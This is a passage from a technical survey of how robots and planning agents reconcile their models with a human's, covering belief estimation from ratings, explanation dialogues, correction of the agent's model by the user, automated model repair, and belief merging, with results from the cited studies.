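The ratings need interpreting, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and use rating scales in different ways. A later version of the method, Persona, which Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, describe, converts a rating σ into a probability as follows:

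p = ½ + ½ · ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r) if σ > s,

p = ½ − ½ · ((s − σ) / s)^(1/r) if σ ≤ s.

Here *s* is the rating a person gives an argument she considers equally likely to be true or false, and *r* measures how much her ratings distort the probabilities. With r = 1.5, a rating of 0.6 means a probability of 0.67 (mild agreement) if *s* is 0.5, but only 0.36 (doubt) if *s* is 0.7.

### What the studies with people found

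In both studies, participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. They rated each of the assistant's arguments, chose a counterargument from a list, and ranked four views of the venue after each round. The researchers compared these rankings with their method's predictions and counted how often the rank correlation was at least 0.75, which for four items means that the two rankings were identical or differed by one swap of neighbours. A random ranking would reach this threshold one time in six.

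In the 2024 study, which had 143 usable participants, the method reached this level in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for three simpler versions. The 2025 study had 184 usable participants and up to five rounds. In each round, Persona used values of *s* and *r* learned from the same person's earlier rounds. The table shows the share of participants whose rankings each method predicted this closely.

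| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| The same *s* and *r* for everyone | 35.3% | 35.9% | 33.7% | 45.1% |
| No conversion of ratings | 32.6% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| A method adapted from Hunter (2015) | 24.5% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Persona's advantage over its two simplified versions was statistically significant in rounds 2 to 4 but not in round 5. In a separate test of how strongly participants believed each argument, Persona did no better than the version without conversion. The update rule therefore seems to matter more than the personal adjustments. Even in the last round, Persona closely predicted the rankings of fewer than half of the participants. For about 14%, the correlation was below −0.25, meaning the predicted order tended to run opposite to theirs.

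Participants' trust in the assistant's arguments also rose from round to round, which Tang and colleagues see as support for the method. But the 2025 paper leaves for future work the use of the estimates to choose better arguments, so the rise is little evidence about whether the estimates help.

Unlike KB_H, the estimate doesn't record which of the human's beliefs depend on which others. The number of situations also doubles with each additional statement, so twenty statements produce more than a million.

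### Finding where two accounts diverge

Sometimes the agent only needs to find where the human's account of its behaviour differs from its own, without learning everything she believes. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, look for this difference in agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Such an agent follows a set of rules, called plans. In Dennis and Oren's simplified language, the agent repeatedly takes in what it perceives, selects the highest-priority rule whose conditions match its beliefs, and carries that rule out. A rule can change the agent's beliefs, trigger an action, or both.

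Each party to the dialogue has its own record of what the agent perceived, believed and did at each moment, and neither can see the other's. The human's record represents her beliefs about the agent's program and history, so KB_H here models the agent rather than its surroundings.

In their example program, a Mars rover drives to a waypoint and then to a site where it drills for a sample. It makes each drive only if it believes the terrain is safe. Suppose that at the waypoint, at moment 6, the rover perceives that the terrain is no longer safe, so it stays there.

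The human asks why the rover didn't drive on at moment 9. Under the protocol, the rover can reply by asking why she thinks it should have. She cites the rule for the second drive, and the rover asks why that rule would have applied. She lists its conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, still had the goal of reaching the site, and believed the terrain was safe. The rover accepts that it was at the waypoint and had the goal, but denies having the belief about the terrain at moment 7. When she asks why, it cites what it perceived at moment 6. The dialogue ends there because the perception came from outside the program, so the program contains no further reason for it.

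The questions generally lead from an action to the rule that triggered it, from the rule to the beliefs that satisfied its conditions, and from each belief to a perception or an earlier rule. The search can also end when one party cites a rule that the other doesn't have, or when they disagree about which rule has priority or whether the action happened. If there are several disagreements, the parties can update their beliefs and then hold another dialogue. Dennis and Oren leave open how the parties should update their beliefs.

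When the agent is one of the parties, Dennis and Oren assume its record is correct, so any error the parties find is the human's. This is more reasonable than assuming an agent is right about the world, because the record concerns its own program and history. But the rover may still have misjudged the terrain. A human who suspects a faulty sensor now knows which reading to check, although the dialogue has no move for challenging that reading.

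### Mistaken and vague answers

Ho and Tran require the most work from the human, who has to check after each proposal whether the robot's plan works in her changed model and whether a shorter plan exists. Tang and colleagues ask her to rate arguments, which is much easier, but she also has to rank the possible views so that Persona can learn how she uses the scale. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, the effort depends on her question. She can accept or query the rover's reasons one at a time when she asks why it did something, but to ask why it didn't do something, she has to know its rules well enough to cite the one she expected it to follow.

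A single mistake by the human can make Ho and Tran's dialogue fail. Suppose she knows that stacking requires holding but forgets this and suggests stacking *b* on *a* straight away. The robot tells her about the precondition, then that the hand isn't holding *b*, and she replies each time that she already knows. By now she would accept the original plan without any explanation, but the robot never repeats a proposal, so it has nothing left to propose. If she instead overlooks a shorter plan that her model allows, the mistake is harder to notice, because she accepts the robot's plan and the dialogue counts as a success.

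In the rover dialogue, accepting a statement ends the questioning about it. If the human absent-mindedly accepts that the terrain looked unsafe, the dialogue can end without the two parties finding their disagreement. Dennis and Oren prove that if each party's picture of the other is accurate before a move, it stays accurate afterwards. But this holds only because their rules let a party assert or accept only what its own record contains, and a forgetful person may break those rules.

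Neither of these protocols accepts vague answers. "That can't be right" is not one of the four responses to a proposal, and in the rover dialogue the human must state exactly when a belief began and ended. Tang and colleagues designed their method for uncertain answers, but it can still produce misleading estimates from them. If the human assigns a probability of 0.5 to the agent's argument about the corridor at the start, the top row of the table rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The estimated probability that she thinks the robot can get through then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, even if she only meant that she had no idea.

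A low rating is ambiguous in another way, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The human may doubt that the corridor is open, or she may doubt that an open corridor is enough for the robot to get through. The agent needs to know which she doubts before it can choose a useful reply.

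## Human correction of the agent's model through dialogue

In the dialogues so far, the human can object to the agent's plan and can sometimes show that it rests on a false belief, but the agent's model doesn't change. If the agent is mistaken, KB_A has to change. Formally, this only swaps the roles: the human supplies the formulas in ε, and the agent adds them and removes whatever they contradict. But people say that something is wrong rather than supplying formulas, often while the robot is already moving, and the agent has to work out what that means for its model.

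### The steps of a correction

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) includes a transcript of a typical correction. A robot asks a person to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and she replies that there are none there. After some negotiation, the robot fetches the scissors and she opens the package.

First, someone has to notice the mismatch. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) offers a definition that a robot could apply by itself. Every instruction relies on certain constraints, for example that the robot can reach the object. A mismatch exists if, for some constraint φ,

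sat_h(φ) = 1 and sat_r(φ) = 0,

meaning that the human assumes φ holds but the robot's information doesn't support it. The constraints concern social norms, conflicts between users, timing, what the robot can perceive or handle, and the logic of the instruction. This definition covers a robot that can't find something the human is counting on. It doesn't cover the scissors, where the robot was counting on something the human knew to be false. A robot in that position sees no obstacle, so it depends on the human to speak up or to do something it didn't expect.

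The agent then has to locate the source of the mismatch. The robot did fetch the scissors, so it may have known where they were and worded its request badly, in which case its model needed no correction. Asking the agent for its reasons can settle such questions. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, describe an agent that learns to tell toy trucks apart. When it wrongly calls something a dump truck, the teacher asks why, and it may answer that it saw a dumper and point to the part. If the part isn't a dumper, the agent has misperceived it and stores it as a counterexample. If the part is a dumper, the agent's rules are wrong, so the teacher tells it that other trucks have dumpers too and names a part that does distinguish the two types. Park and colleagues found that agents learned from fewer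 examples when they could explain themselves this way.

Next, the agent proposes a change to its model and checks it. Deleting "the scissors are on the coffee table" would stop the bad request, but the agent would then have no location for the scissors and couldn't plan to use them until it looked or asked. The agent should therefore check that the human's statement follows from the new model, that the model is consistent, and that it still supports the plans that worked before.

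After the human corrects its model, the agent replans. A symbolic planner can plan again from the current state, but the learned controller that moves the robot's arm may not follow the new plan. *RoboThink* (2026), which pairs a reasoning agent with such controllers, reports that one controller completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes once the robot had made three batches of movements towards the wrong task. With a remedy, the two controllers tested completed the requested task in 96% and 100% of episodes.

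Finally, the human confirms that the agent has understood. Relying on a simple "yes" is risky. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed users of a robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks and found a notable mismatch between how well people understood the robot and how well they thought they did. It would be better for the agent to state what it has changed, so that the human can catch a wrong edit before the agent acts on it.

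### Messages in both directions

Most earlier methods treat one party as the expert, as Moorman and colleagues point out. In learning from demonstration the robot copies the human, and in coaching the human learns from the robot. Their own framework lets each learn from the other, and they formulate it in terms of policies. A policy specifies what a party does in each situation. Let π_A be the agent's actual policy and π̂_A the human's prediction of it, and let π_H and π̂_H be the human's policy and the agent's prediction of that. The problem is to choose two sets of messages, one for each direction, that reduce the distances

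D(π_A, π̂_A) and D(π_H, π̂_H).

Suppose a robot and a human are packing ten items: three glasses, two heavy pots and five books. The human knows the glasses go in the padded box, but the robot would put them with the books. The robot can't lift the pots, but the human thinks it can. Let D be the share of items for which a prediction is wrong.

| Stage | Human's prediction of the robot | Robot's prediction of the human |
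|---|---|---|
| At the start | Wrong for 5 of 10 | Wrong for 3 of 10 |
| The human says that glasses go in the padded box | Wrong for 2 of 10 | Correct |
| The robot says that it can't lift the pots | Correct | Correct |

The human's message reduces both distances, because the robot now packs the glasses as she expected and also expects her to do the same.

But the two distances measure only how well the parties predict each other. The robot could have announced that it puts glasses in with the books, and the human could have announced that she doesn't. Each would correctly predict how the other packs glasses, but the robot would still break some. The distances would also be zero if neither party had heard of the padded box. Something else has to ensure that the messages improve the models.

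The experiment that Moorman and colleagues propose avoids this problem because its models are incomplete but contain nothing false, so adding what the other party knows can't cause a contradiction. This suits the packing example, where each party lacks a fact, but not a robot that believes a closed drawer is open, because that robot has to give up a belief. The distinction isn't sharp, since a planning model that lacks a precondition also predicts that an action will work when it won't. Still, the agent can correct such a model by adding the missing precondition, without deciding which of two conflicting statements to believe.

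In one pipeline, a dialogue starts when the human interrupts the robot or does something that contradicts its expectations. A large language model interprets what she says and identifies the missing facts behind the misunderstanding. If the robot lacks these facts, they are added to its model, and if the human lacks them, the robot tells her what they are. The human also restates the update, which gives the robot some evidence that she has understood it.

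Moorman and colleagues report no results from their proposed experiment, and they don't appear to have published any since. It is therefore unknown how often their language model would identify the right facts.

### An assistive robot that its user can correct

Besch and colleagues built and tested a system for their wheelchair-mounted robot. The robot has a database of known object types, a world model of the objects it has located, and an action model of which actions are available and which are blocked by an unmet precondition. It compares the user's question with these models to infer where the user's beliefs differ from its own.

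A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the action and the object, then checks in a fixed order whether the database contains that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the world model contains the object, and whether a precondition blocks the action. These checks lead to one of five explanations.

| Explanation | Example | Can the user correct it? |
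|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know this kind of object | It has no entry for pineapples | Usually not without an expert |
| The action is available after all | It can grasp the apple | Yes, if the robot has overlooked an object |
| It hasn't located the object | It knows about mugs but sees no purple one | Yes |
| A precondition is unmet | It can't pour because it isn't holding the thermos | Yes |
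| It has no training for the action | It can't cut an apple | Usually not without an expert |

If the user disputes an unmet precondition, for example by saying "But the microwave is open!", the language model matches her words to a fact in the world model and overwrites that fact. If she insists that an object is there, a second check compares her description with the camera image. If they match, the robot suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If they don't, or if moving doesn't help, the robot adds the object to the world model on her word and asks her to steer the arm towards it to supply its position.

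Besch and colleagues first tried this on the real robot, with the experimenters as users. The robot answered all their questions correctly. In a second sequence they corrected it about a greenish cup and a thermos, and it then offered the two blocked grasps again and completed them. They then ran 40 short episodes three times each on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot with the same models.

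| Test | Episodes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting a movement to find an object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many errors in the second test came from names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the score to 92.4%. A model that saw the camera image but had no access to the robot's models did considerably worse in all three tests, so the explanations depended on more than common sense.

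These numbers come from only 11 episodes, each run three times, so the improvement from the dictionary amounts to between four and five conversations. One of the researchers and the language model that produced the answers judged whether the answers were correct, though the two agreed closely. No people with motor impairments took part, and Besch and colleagues say that a user study should follow. The simulated tests measure whether the robot explains a failure correctly and suggests a sensible movement, but not whether it overwrites the right fact when the user objects.

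### How often the edit is the right one

People have corrected symbolic models for some time, but nobody seems to have measured how often spoken corrections from ordinary users lead to the right edit. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Guan and colleagues used human feedback and PDDL-checking software to improve models written by a language model. *InterPreT* (2024) lets a robot learn facts and actions from a person's comments and compiles them into PDDL. It solved 73% of the hardest set of simulated tasks, but this success rate doesn't measure whether the model is correct, since a robot can complete a task with a faulty model or fail with a correct one.

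The closest direct measurement starts from faulty models instead of human speech. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked language models to correct 12 planning domains in which earlier researchers had created errors by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. On average, 93% of the best model's edits matched a real error, and it found 83% of the errors. The figures were 69% and 41% for a conventional repair algorithm, which looks for the fewest edits that give the correct results on a set of test plans.

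The language model had an advantage over the algorithm, which ignores names, because it could use them as clues. An action called "open door" that lacks the effect "door is open" looks wrong to anyone who knows English. An agent given a person's correction as a further clue might do better still. However, an engineer's honest mistake may look sensible and so be harder to spot than the obvious gap left by deleting an effect at random.

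### Vague speech

Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, recorded how people correct a machine when nobody tells them what to say. They asked 42 participants to direct a "trainee robot", played by an actor in mirrored sunglasses, as it sorted twelve pieces of clothing into baskets. With 26 participants, the actor deliberately mishandled six of the pieces.

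Some participants explained the error. After the actor threw a garment at one participant, they said they were not a basket and pointed out what was. Others said only "No, not that one", or repeated the instruction more loudly or in more detail. These responses show that the action was wrong but not why. The robot may have confused two baskets, misheard the instruction or dropped the garment by accident, and only the first calls for a change to its model.

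People also blamed themselves. They said "sorry" 31 times about items that went wrong and 15 times about the others, and some doubted their own instructions. Someone who thinks they caused the error may rephrase their request instead of correcting the robot.

An agent can misunderstand even a clear remark by mistaking its subject. In another transcript from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, the human wants the tissue paper in a gift box to lie flatter, but the robot interprets her remark as being about the ribbons.

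Language models can repair some of this vagueness. In *RoboThink*'s tests, a robot controller failed about half the time when given reworded instructions, such as "The stove needs to be on now" instead of "turn on the stove". An agent that monitored the robot's movements raised the success rate to 57%, and rewriting indirect requests as plain commands raised it to 73%. But those requests had a definite meaning that rewriting could recover, while an agent told "Not that one" would have to ask what the person meant.

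### Corrections that express a preference

A user who says "Don't carry coffee over my laptop" is telling the robot what she wants, and the robot's model of the world may already be accurate. If the robot records the instruction as a precondition, making the action impossible, it will find no plan when the only route passes over the laptop. If it records a large penalty instead, it can still take that route when it has to.

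*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) takes the second approach. Users type corrections, and the robot updates a learned reward, a score for how good each movement is. After a series of corrections, the reward matched the preference the researchers had assigned to the participant in advance. Assigning preferences let the researchers check the result, but it also meant that every correction was about a preference, so the robot didn't have to tell preferences from facts.

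A preference may also apply only once. *TellOnce* (2026), a system for programming assistants, stores a correction as a lasting rule only if it should remain useful in future tasks. It then compares the rule with the user's original words and with existing rules. A household robot would need a similar filter to avoid treating "use the other door" as a permanent ban on the first one.

### Fixes that break other plans

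Suppose the assistive robot refuses to pour because it thinks it isn't holding the thermos, and the user tells it that it is. The robot could correct that fact, or it could delete the rule that pouring requires holding something. Either edit allows it to pour, but if it deletes the rule, it may later try to pour with an empty gripper. Besch and colleagues avoid this by letting users change only facts about the current scene, but then users can't correct a rule that is wrong.

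Systems that retain what they learn from corrections run more of this risk. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) aims to turn comments about a single error into skills that a robot can use across many tasks. In the user study in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), participants correct a robot that is standing a cup upright on a table, for example by telling it to grasp the cup from the top. The robot can reuse what it learned to stand a box upright on a shelf, but grasping from the top is bad advice if the next shelf up is close.

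An agent can catch many such errors by rerunning old plans after each edit. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher did this with plans that should work and plans that should fail. The language model whose edits were 93% accurate passed only 82% of these tests on average, and 6% in its worst domain. Its pass rate was lower than its accuracy because a single wrong or missing edit can spoil many plans. When the language models were given the test plans beforehand, the best pass rate rose to 92%. The conventional algorithm is guaranteed to pass every test, but it found fewer than half of the real errors, so passing the tests doesn't show that the agent has made the right correction.

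Leaving the check to the user also has problems. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that people found it easier to edit a plan with help from a language model, but their final plans were no better. They still had to make sure that each change fitted the rest of the plan. This check is harder for someone correcting a robot's model, because the plans that the correction affects may not exist yet.

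### A human who is wrong

A robot that changes its model whenever the user objects will adopt the user's mistakes. The user may be remembering where the scissors were yesterday, or may mean a different drawer. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in a text-based simulation of household tasks in *Knowing When to Yield*. At each of 162 points, a simulated speaker told the agent where an object was, once truthfully and once falsely. Because half the claims were false, an agent that always accepted them was right half the time. An agent that could look for itself rejected some of the false claims, such as when it was told that a cabinet held a saltshaker but found only a bottle and a plate inside.

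The mistakes did little damage in these tests. Even the agent that accepted everything it was told completed all of its tasks, because it searched elsewhere after finding the wrong cabinet empty. A false claim that the stove is off could do more harm than sending the agent to the wrong cabinet. A mistaken correction is also harder to undo if the agent has no record of its source. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system for handing over unfinished work that tracks where its information came from. A robot that did the same could withdraw everything it had accepted from one mistaken remark and keep the rest of its model.

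## Computing a repair of the agent's model from a human's objection

When a human tells an agent that a plan will work or fail, the agent can look for the fewest changes to its own model that make the statement true in that model. Planning researchers call this model repair. It reverses explanation, in which the agent changes the human's model.

The agent has less information when it repairs its own model than when it explains a plan. The corrections in an explanation all come from M_A, so the agent can list the candidates in advance. The corrections in a repair would come from M_H, but the agent usually has only the human's verdict on a plan or two, so it must consider every edit its vocabulary allows. Checking a repair is easy, however. The human says only that her plan works, not that it is optimal, so the agent just has to run the plan in the edited model.

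### Plans that should work

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) starts from a plan that is known to be valid but fails in the model. In the basic version of the method, the agent can remove a precondition from an action, add a fact to those the action makes true, or remove one from those it makes false. Other edits, such as adding a precondition, could only make the plan harder to carry out. The repair must be as small as possible, because otherwise the agent could always remove every precondition in the plan and let the last action achieve the whole goal.

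The agent runs the plan until a step fails because a fact it requires isn't true. To fix this, the agent must edit its model to drop the requirement, let an earlier step make the fact true, or stop an earlier step from making it false. Each failure therefore gives a set of possible edits. As in the search for a smallest explanation by Vasileiou and colleagues, the agent then finds a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from each set found so far. It applies those edits and runs the plan again.

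Lin and colleagues' example uses letters, but we can restate it with a cleaning robot. At the start, there is water and all the other facts are false.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | Water | Bucket full | Floor mopped |
| Mop | Bucket full, mop wet | Floor mopped | |
| Disinfect | Mop wet, floor mopped | Floor disinfected | |

The human says that the robot can disinfect the floor by refilling the bucket, mopping, refilling again and disinfecting.

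| Round | Edits tried | First failure | Edits that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Mop: the mop isn't wet | Mopping needs no wet mop; refilling wets the mop |
| 2 | Mopping needs no wet mop | Disinfect: the mop isn't wet | Disinfecting needs no wet mop; refilling wets the mop; mopping wets the mop |
| 3 | Refilling wets the mop | Disinfect: the floor isn't mopped | Disinfecting needs no mopped floor; refilling doesn't spoil a mopped floor; refilling mops the floor |
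| 4 | Refilling wets the mop and doesn't spoil a mopped floor | None | |

This repair takes two edits, while removing all the unmet preconditions would take three. But two other repairs also take two edits, because the agent could combine "refilling wets the mop" with either of the other edits from the third round. In one of these, the robot mops the floor by refilling a bucket. The method treats all three two-edit repairs as equally good.

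The method is also fast. Lin and colleagues planted errors in 38 planning domains and created 5,460 problems with one plan each. The method solved all but one within half a second. About 73% of its edits undid a planted error, compared with 76% on 243 problems with a set of plans each. Lin and colleagues don't treat these percentages as a measure of quality. Someone debugging a real model doesn't know where the errors are, so she can say which repair she prefers but not which is correct.

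People may also leave details out of a plan, such as which of two buckets to refill. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) allows blanks in a plan and computes the repair as a minimal correction set. The edited model must accept at least one way of filling in the blanks. The agent learns less from a plan with blanks, because it can fill them in whichever way requires the fewest edits.

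### Plans that should fail

Working plans can reveal that a model is too strict, but not that it is too permissive. If the agent's model is only missing a precondition, every plan that works in reality also works in the model, so the human has to point out a plan that the model wrongly accepts. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to such plans, provided that the human also names the first step that fails. The agent can then add a precondition to that step, or edit earlier actions so that one of the step's existing preconditions is no longer met.

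A failing plan usually leaves many more possible repairs open than a working one. Suppose the human says that the robot can't move after stretching out its arm, and the agent's model has no precondition about the arm for moving. The agent could add the precondition "the arm is tucked", but it could also add "the lights are on" or any other fact that is false at that moment. Working plans help narrow down the repairs. If the human also says that the robot can move in the dark with its arm tucked, the lights can't be the reason.

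An edit that makes one plan fail can also break another plan that should work. The method therefore records that a repair containing certain edits must also contain at least one of certain others.

Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete if the model lists every concrete action separately, whether the human provides working plans or only failing ones. For failing plans, Lin and colleagues prove this by translating the hitting-set problem into a repair problem with a single action. Each set becomes a task in which every fact is true except those in the set, and the action must fail. It fails only if at least one of its preconditions is in the set, so a smallest set of preconditions that makes it fail in every task is a smallest hitting set. Finding a smallest explanation is probably harder, since it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Repair also becomes harder if the human says that the task can be done but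 gives no plan. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) report in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that this version is PSPACE-complete.

Lin and colleagues tested the extended method on three models with errors added by hand. In one model, a robot could pick up or stack blocks without checking that they were clear. The method found every error and made no wrong edits. When given only working plans, it found nothing to repair in two of the three models.

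They also planted random errors in 15 domains, making some actions too strict and others too permissive. Averaged over the domains, adding failing plans raised the share of errors found from 26% to 44%. The share of edits that were correct stayed about the same, at 67% compared with 70%. (The paper says that this share rose in more than half of the domains, but its own table shows a rise in five, a tie in three and a fall in seven.)

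The method can satisfy every plan and still miss most of the errors, because the plans may never depend on the faulty parts of the model. Given 14 plans in a domain about a robot that tidies up, the method made only correct edits but found just 17% of the errors. The true repair may also be larger than the smallest one that fits the plans.

All of this assumes that the human is right about every plan. If her statements contradict each other, no repair exists, and Lin and colleagues note that their algorithm then never stops.

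### One objection, several repairs

In a simplified version of the Fetch example, the agent's model says that moving requires a tucked arm and that the arm starts untucked. The human says that the robot can simply move. The agent can make this true in its model by deleting the precondition or by changing the initial state so that the arm is already tucked. Each repair takes one edit, so the agent can't tell from her objection whether it is wrong about the rule or about the arm's initial position.

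Lin and colleagues' methods would delete the precondition, because they never edit the initial state. This makes sense for an engineer debugging rules that many tasks share, but a robot may well be wrong about the scene in front of it. In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues made unsolvable tasks solvable by changing only the initial state. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot cite two methods from 2025 that can change both. The hitting-set method could also change both if we treated the initial state as the effects of an imaginary first action, which the agent could edit like any other action.

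A second plan separates the two repairs. The robot first stretches out its arm, which untucks it if it was tucked, and then moves.

| Agent's model | Move | Stretch out the arm, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | Fails | Fails |
| Moving no longer requires a tucked arm | Works | Works |
| The arm is tucked at the start | Works | Fails |

If the human says the second plan works too, the only single-edit repair is to delete the precondition. If she says it fails when the robot tries to move, the only single-edit repair is to change the initial state.

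The agent could find this second plan automatically. Lin and colleagues created their test problems by having a planner search for plans that work in one model but not in another. An agent could run the same search on two repaired models and ask the human about the plan it finds. If no such plan exists, the choice between the repairs doesn't affect which plans work for the current task, although it may matter for later ones. The human also has to know the answer, and she may have seen the robot drive off many times without noticing what its arm was doing.

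The agent can also plan without choosing between the repairs. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) looks for a plan that works in as many candidate models as possible. Here, tucking the arm and then moving works under both repairs, as long as the robot can safely repeat the tuck. But a human who thinks the tuck is unnecessary will still find that plan wasteful.

### Ranking repairs by plausibility

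Bercher and colleagues find that most repair methods minimise the number of edits, which is easy to measure but may not produce the model people want. In the Fetch example, deleting the precondition and changing the initial state each count as one edit, but the deletion affects every future task, while the change affects only this one. An agent could instead prefer repairs that accept the human's plan without ruling out plans that worked before, but comparing everything that two models allow can be computationally very hard.

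The agent can also show the human the disputed parts of the model. Bercher and colleagues describe RADAR, a decision-support system from 2020 that explains its plans by model reconciliation and lets the user override some statements in the explanation. This limits her choice to parts of the model that matter for the plan, but she still has to decide which are wrong.

In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) use a language model to judge which edits are plausible. They removed one to four facts from the initial states of planning tasks, so that a given plan no longer worked, and looked for edits that would make it work again. They counted only some of the possible edits as reasonable. If furniture and walls blocked a cleaning robot's path, for example, removing a chair was reasonable, but not removing a wall.

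GPT-4 was tested in three roles. It proposed a repair by itself, chose among repairs that a search had found, or ranked up to 20 edits by plausibility before the search began. In the third role, each edit received a penalty larger than the combined penalties of all the edits ranked above it, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The search would therefore choose a repair with the top three edits over one with only the fourth, because it put plausibility ahead of the number of edits.

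| Role of GPT-4 | Problems with a working repair | Reasonable repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a repair alone | 493 of 563 | 264 (54% of working repairs) |
| Chooses after the search | 258 of 563 | 164 (64%) |
| Ranks edits before the search | 375 of 563 | 278 (74%) |

The middle row sums the results across domains because the total printed in the paper is lower. GPT-4 alone found the most working repairs, since the searches often ran out of time or lacked the edits they needed. Ranking the edits first produced slightly more reasonable repairs, but the results varied widely between domains. All 207 repairs were reasonable in a travel domain, compared with 11 of 67 for the cleaning robot.

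Newer language models are much better at a related task. In tests by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, the best model's edits were 93% accurate, compared with only 48% for GPT-4o. The tests left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, so they don't show how accurate the models' edits would be in one.

The 2023 experiment is only indirect evidence about human objections, because Caglar and colleagues asked which changes to the world would be reasonable, not which errors a model was likely to contain. A chair is easier to remove than a wall, but that doesn't make the robot's map more likely to be wrong about the chair. All the edits also concerned the initial state, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether a fact or a rule was wrong, as the agent does in the Fetch example.

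*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025), a dissertation, also distinguishes correcting a model from changing the world. It defines an "excuse" as a set of changes to the robot's model that would make the human's plan optimal. In one example, the human doesn't know that a door is locked. Recording the door as unlocked would make her plan work in the robot's model, but that record would be false. Caglar therefore has the robot first correct her model and then tell her which further changes would make her plan optimal.

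Plausibility can also mislead an agent about unusual rules. Few people would guess that Fetch must tuck its arm before driving, and a language model that ranks edits by general knowledge might rate the rule as a likely mistake. Its ranking would then favor a newcomer's objection because the rule seems implausible, which is also why the newcomer objected.

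## Combining two conflicting knowledge bases without presuming one is right

In most of the methods so far, it is fixed in advance whose statements prevail. An agent that explains a plan keeps its own model, and an agent that repairs its model takes the human's verdict as true. If neither party has priority, logic can be used to find what they agree on and where they conflict, but resolving the conflicts requires something beyond logic.

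### Merging under constraints

Belief merging turns several knowledge bases into a single consistent one. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) surveys the main methods. A merging operator takes the knowledge bases and an integrity constraint μ, a formula that the result must satisfy whatever the parties believe. For instance, μ might state that a cup can't be in two drawers at once.

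Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine postulates for merging. The result must satisfy μ, and it must be consistent if μ is. If the knowledge bases are consistent with each other and with μ, the result is all of them combined with μ. Replacing a knowledge base with a logically equivalent one doesn't change the result. Four more postulates cover what happens when two groups of knowledge bases join or when μ becomes stricter.

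The remaining postulate, fairness, requires that if two knowledge bases each entail μ, the merged result is consistent with one of them only if it is also consistent with the other. A fair operator therefore cannot adopt the agent's view in a form that contradicts the human's, or vice versa.

Many merging operators select situations by their distance from the knowledge bases. The distance between two situations is the number of simple statements on which they differ, and the distance from a situation to a knowledge base is its distance to the nearest situation in which all of that knowledge base is true. For each situation that μ allows, the operator adds up the distances to the knowledge bases, and it keeps the situations with the smallest total.

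Suppose *p* means that the cup is in the left drawer, and *q* that it is clean. The agent believes both, and the human believes *q* but not *p*:

KB_A = {p, q}, KB_H = {¬p, q}.

| Situation | Distance from KB_A | Distance from KB_H | Total, equal weights | Total, human's distance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left drawer, clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not left drawer, clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left drawer, dirty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
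| Not left drawer, dirty | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With equal weights, the top two situations tie, so the merged knowledge base entails *q* and leaves *p* undecided. Raising the human's weight from 1 to 2, or even to 1.01, leaves only the second situation, in which the cup is clean and not in the left drawer. The weights determine *p* but don't affect *q*, because the parties agree on *q*.

In *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021), such weights represent the reliability of the sources. The operator provides no way to check whether the weights are accurate. The parties also can't simply rate their own statements, since, as Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out, the same number may mean different things to each of them.

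Doubling the human's weight has the same effect as adding a second person with identical beliefs. Copies should therefore not count as separate sources, or an agent could outvote the human by entering its map twice. A majority is some evidence of the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The theorem doesn't help when one agent and one human disagree, because neither has a majority.

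An operator can also favour one party without weights. Konieczny and Pino Pérez show that merging a single knowledge base under a constraint amounts to AGM revision, with the constraint as the new information. If an engineer enters the human's statement as a constraint instead of as a second knowledge base, the agent has to accept it.

### Compromises nobody believes

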